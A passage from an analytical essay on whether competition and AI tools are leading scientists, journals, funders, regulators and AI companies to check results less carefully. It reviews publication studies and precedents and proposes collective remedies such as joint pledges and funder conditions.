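Cao and You are affiliated with CSPaper, an AI reviewing service for computer science, so they have an interest in their conclusion. They also overstate the danger when they call the collapse of honest effort a "mathematical inevitability". The collapse is inevitable only if checking capacity stays fixed while claims multiply, and some journals have expanded theirs.

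### Do researchers who use AI check less?

The most widely quoted figures on AI and scientific output come from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025). They searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints for word patterns typical of language models, and dated each author's adoption of AI from the first abstract that matched. After that date, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% more on the social science server SSRN, compared with similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

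Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet found a trap in the dating, which they explain in their *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026). In the month before an author's first flagged paper, the author by definition had no flagged papers, and such months tend to be ones with few papers of any kind. An ordinary month afterwards then looks like an increase. If software flags 30% of papers at random, output will seem to rise by

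$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.3} - 1 \approx 43\%$$

although nothing has changed. When they flagged abstracts containing ordinary words such as "data" or "paper", they got an apparent rise as large as the one from an AI detector. As *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) points out, this doesn't mean that AI has no effect on output, only that the method can't measure it.

Kusumegi and colleagues reply in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) that the distortion is real but explains only part of the rise. AI users' output was still 13% to 20% higher than a baseline built from random flags at the same rate as their detector. Comparing the same authors in 2022 and 2024 gave 17% to 25%, and the most cautious method gave about 7%. None of these methods shows that AI caused the increase, since people who are about to write more may also be keener to try AI.

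AI users probably did write more, but not by as much as the famous figures suggest. The data end in June 2024, and AI use has grown a lot since. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantive AI use rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in August.

Researchers can write more papers without checking each one less. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, and less likely if they did. Referees can therefore no longer treat sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work, but researchers may still be checking their results as thoroughly as before. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), a study of about 2.5 million papers, gives another reason not to assume that research habits have already changed.

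The best evidence that competition makes scientists less careful comes from structural biology and doesn't involve AI. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, which includes scores for how well each structure fits the measurements. They estimated how promising each protein was by predicting its citations from facts known before anyone started work on it. Researchers finished the most promising structures over two months faster than the least promising, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

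Important proteins may be harder to solve, but that probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, because it was weaker among government-funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the database and who cared less about publishing first. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they told some researchers that a project was highly competitive. Those researchers expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

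Competition did relax standards in this case. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

### Journals and conferences

In *More Versus Better*, published in the management journal *Organization Science*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that submissions to the journal had risen by 42% since ChatGPT appeared, and that papers with AI-assisted writing accounted for nearly all of the rise.

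The journal maintained its standards. Editors rejected 69.6% of mostly AI-written papers without sending them to referees, compared with 43.7% of papers with little or no AI writing. They invited revisions on 3.2% of the first group and 11.9% of the second. But the journal had to increase the number of deputy editors from six to eleven and of active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Gartenberg and colleagues write that "the humans are getting tired." All of these editors are volunteers, and some deputy editors handle over 250 manuscripts a year.

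Gartenberg and colleagues also tested whether competition was responsible for the rise in AI-assisted submissions. Many business schools reward publication in the 24 journals that the University of Texas at Dallas has used to rank schools since 2005. The researchers identified 48 schools that published much more in those journals after the ranking began, and matched each with a school that had reacted less. After ChatGPT appeared, AI-assisted submissions rose more at the 48 schools than at the schools they were matched with.

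The rise was largest for papers with light AI assistance, which did as well with editors as human-written ones. For mostly AI-written papers it was small, and not statistically significant when schools in mainland China and Hong Kong were excluded. Pressure to publish therefore explains some of the extra papers, but less clearly the worst of them. These schools were also competing for a place in a ranking, and AI only made it easier to compete.

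Other institutions have relaxed their checks. Between them, the two main US science funders have cut back outside reviews and panel discussions, and many ICLR referees seem to have let AI write their reviews. AI probably added to the load on reviewers, but nobody has separated its effect from those of tighter budgets and the lapse in government funding.

### The race to announce

AI companies compete more directly. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on 19 July, after three former medallists had marked its model's answers. Google DeepMind had its model's answers marked by the contest's official coordinators and announced the result two days later. Both models scored 35 out of 42, so the quicker check brought OpenAI the first headlines with no visible downside.

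Results in 2026 were harder to check. OpenAI announced its Yang-Mills proof before most physicists could read it, and Alpöge released the Riemann proof without a readable paper. OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts, but outsiders had not reviewed most of them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising the company called that release "the beginning, not the completion".

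These releases had no referees, which was normal because mathematicians have posted papers before peer review for decades. But mathematicians also expect authors to have read and understood their own proofs, and the companies dropped that expectation. The standard for correctness did not fall where a Lean certificate covered the main theorem.

OpenAI started work on the Navier-Stokes problem because of rumours, which shows that it was racing but not that it skipped a check it would otherwise have done. Later that autumn, while still racing with Anthropic, OpenAI added checks by recruiting outside specialists to examine its results. Criticism from mathematicians, including the Fields medallists' declaration in September, probably contributed to that decision.

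### Regulators and countries

Governments have relaxed checks under competitive pressure before. Russia approved its Covid-19 vaccine, Sputnik V, on 11 August 2020 after trials in 76 people, before starting the large trial that normally precedes approval. The name recalled the space race, and officials presented the approval as a world first. The large trial later found the vaccine about 92% effective, but Russia did not have that evidence when it approved the vaccine.

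Deadlines can also lead reviewers to check less. A 1992 US law set them for drug reviews, partly because new drugs were reaching European patients sooner. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs, although Food and Drug Administration staff disputed the analysis.

Neither case involved AI. Google DeepMind now urges governments to treat scientists' access to AI agents as an urgent strategic priority, and says that a country's ability to use agents throughout its science may matter more than whether it can train its own leading model. It wants researchers to be able to choose their tools "without excessive approvals or complex procurement". A government worried about falling behind might take that as a reason to drop useful checks along with pointless ones. But the company sells such tools,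 and it also calls for independent evaluation of them.

### Reputation, and checks that were not worth keeping

The two-institution game assumes that the institutions meet once, but real institutions meet every year and remember what happened. Suppose each checks carefully until it sees a hasty result from the other, and checks fast from then on. An institution that stays careful earns 3 units a year. One that checks fast from the start earns 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, so it gains one unit once and then loses one unit a year. Checking fast is the better choice only if the institution values a unit earned next year less than half as much as a unit earned this year.

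Reputation may be why much science remains careful. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that careers rarely depend on publication counts alone, and that colleagues' esteem can protect quality in some fields. But reputation protects quality only if others can see who checked their work. When an AI agent's logs stay private, a careful paper and a hasty one may look the same for years. A startup that needs to raise money within six months may also care little about its reputation next year.

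Losing a race may also be less damaging than scientists fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that structural biologists who came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention. If the careful institution in the game earned 2.5 against a fast rival instead of 1, careful checking would become the better response to a fast rival, while fast checking would remain the better response to a careful one. One of the two institutions would then probably check carefully, which is better than neither doing so.

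The other objection is that some of the checks being dropped were never worth much. Gartenberg and colleagues note that *Nature* did not require outside review of every article until 1973, and *The Lancet* did not until 1976. If a program finds more errors than a second referee does, a journal that replaces the referee has become more efficient, and the game wrongly classes it as hasty. Before dropping the old check entirely, a journal could test this by keeping it for a random 5% of papers and counting the serious errors that only the old check catches.

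### What one institution can do alone

Some remedies work even if nobody else adopts them. Others put the first adopter at a disadvantage.

| Remedy | Who could start it | What happens if rivals don't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Judge job candidates on a few papers that the committee reads | One university | It may slip in rankings, but can hire careful people whom others undervalue |
| Audit a random sample of accepted papers | One journal | Some authors go elsewhere, probably the hasty ones |
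| Make checking a condition of grants | One large funder | Researchers with other money escape the rule |
| Demand complete agent logs | Several journals together | Authors submit to a journal that doesn't ask |
| Wait for outside checks before announcing | Several AI companies together | A rival may take the credit |

A large funder is the most useful place to start because its conditions bind many competitors at once, so none of its grantees loses ground to another by checking carefully. Smaldino and McElreath's model suggests that the funder should also change what it rewards, since some careless groups escape penalties by luck. A funder that considers only a group's three best papers removes much of the advantage of publishing twenty.

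Journals have solved this problem together before. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would stop publishing clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Between May and October 2005, as the deadline passed, the number of trials on the main American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714. A journal acting alone would mostly have lost papers to the others. Business journals could also act together, since much of a business school's ranking depends on 24 of them. If all 24 required the same evidence of checking, few ambitious authors could avoid it.

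The editor-in-chief of *Organization Science* said in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) that journals should design a new system from scratch instead of adjusting peer review, and that this would take a large collective effort. Such efforts usually stall because, as Smaldino and McElreath observe, early adopters are put at a disadvantage. Journals could avoid this by each signing a rule that takes effect only when, say, 15 of the 24 have signed, so that none is at a disadvantage for signing first.

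Companies can make joint promises too. In September 2020, a month after Russia approved a Covid-19 vaccine, nine vaccine makers pledged not to seek approval for theirs until a large trial had shown that it was safe and effective. AI companies could agree not to announce a major result until outsiders can read the proof or data. OpenAI and Anthropic already both support the evaluation of AI mathematics through a Simons Foundation fund, so neither has to worry that it is paying while its rival saves the money.

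A pledge to delay announcements is harder to keep than one to share costs, because a single company that breaks it gets all the attention. Rivals that agree to slow down may also face problems under competition law. A professional society could avoid both problems by setting one short waiting period for everyone and refusing prizes and conference talks for results announced before it ends.
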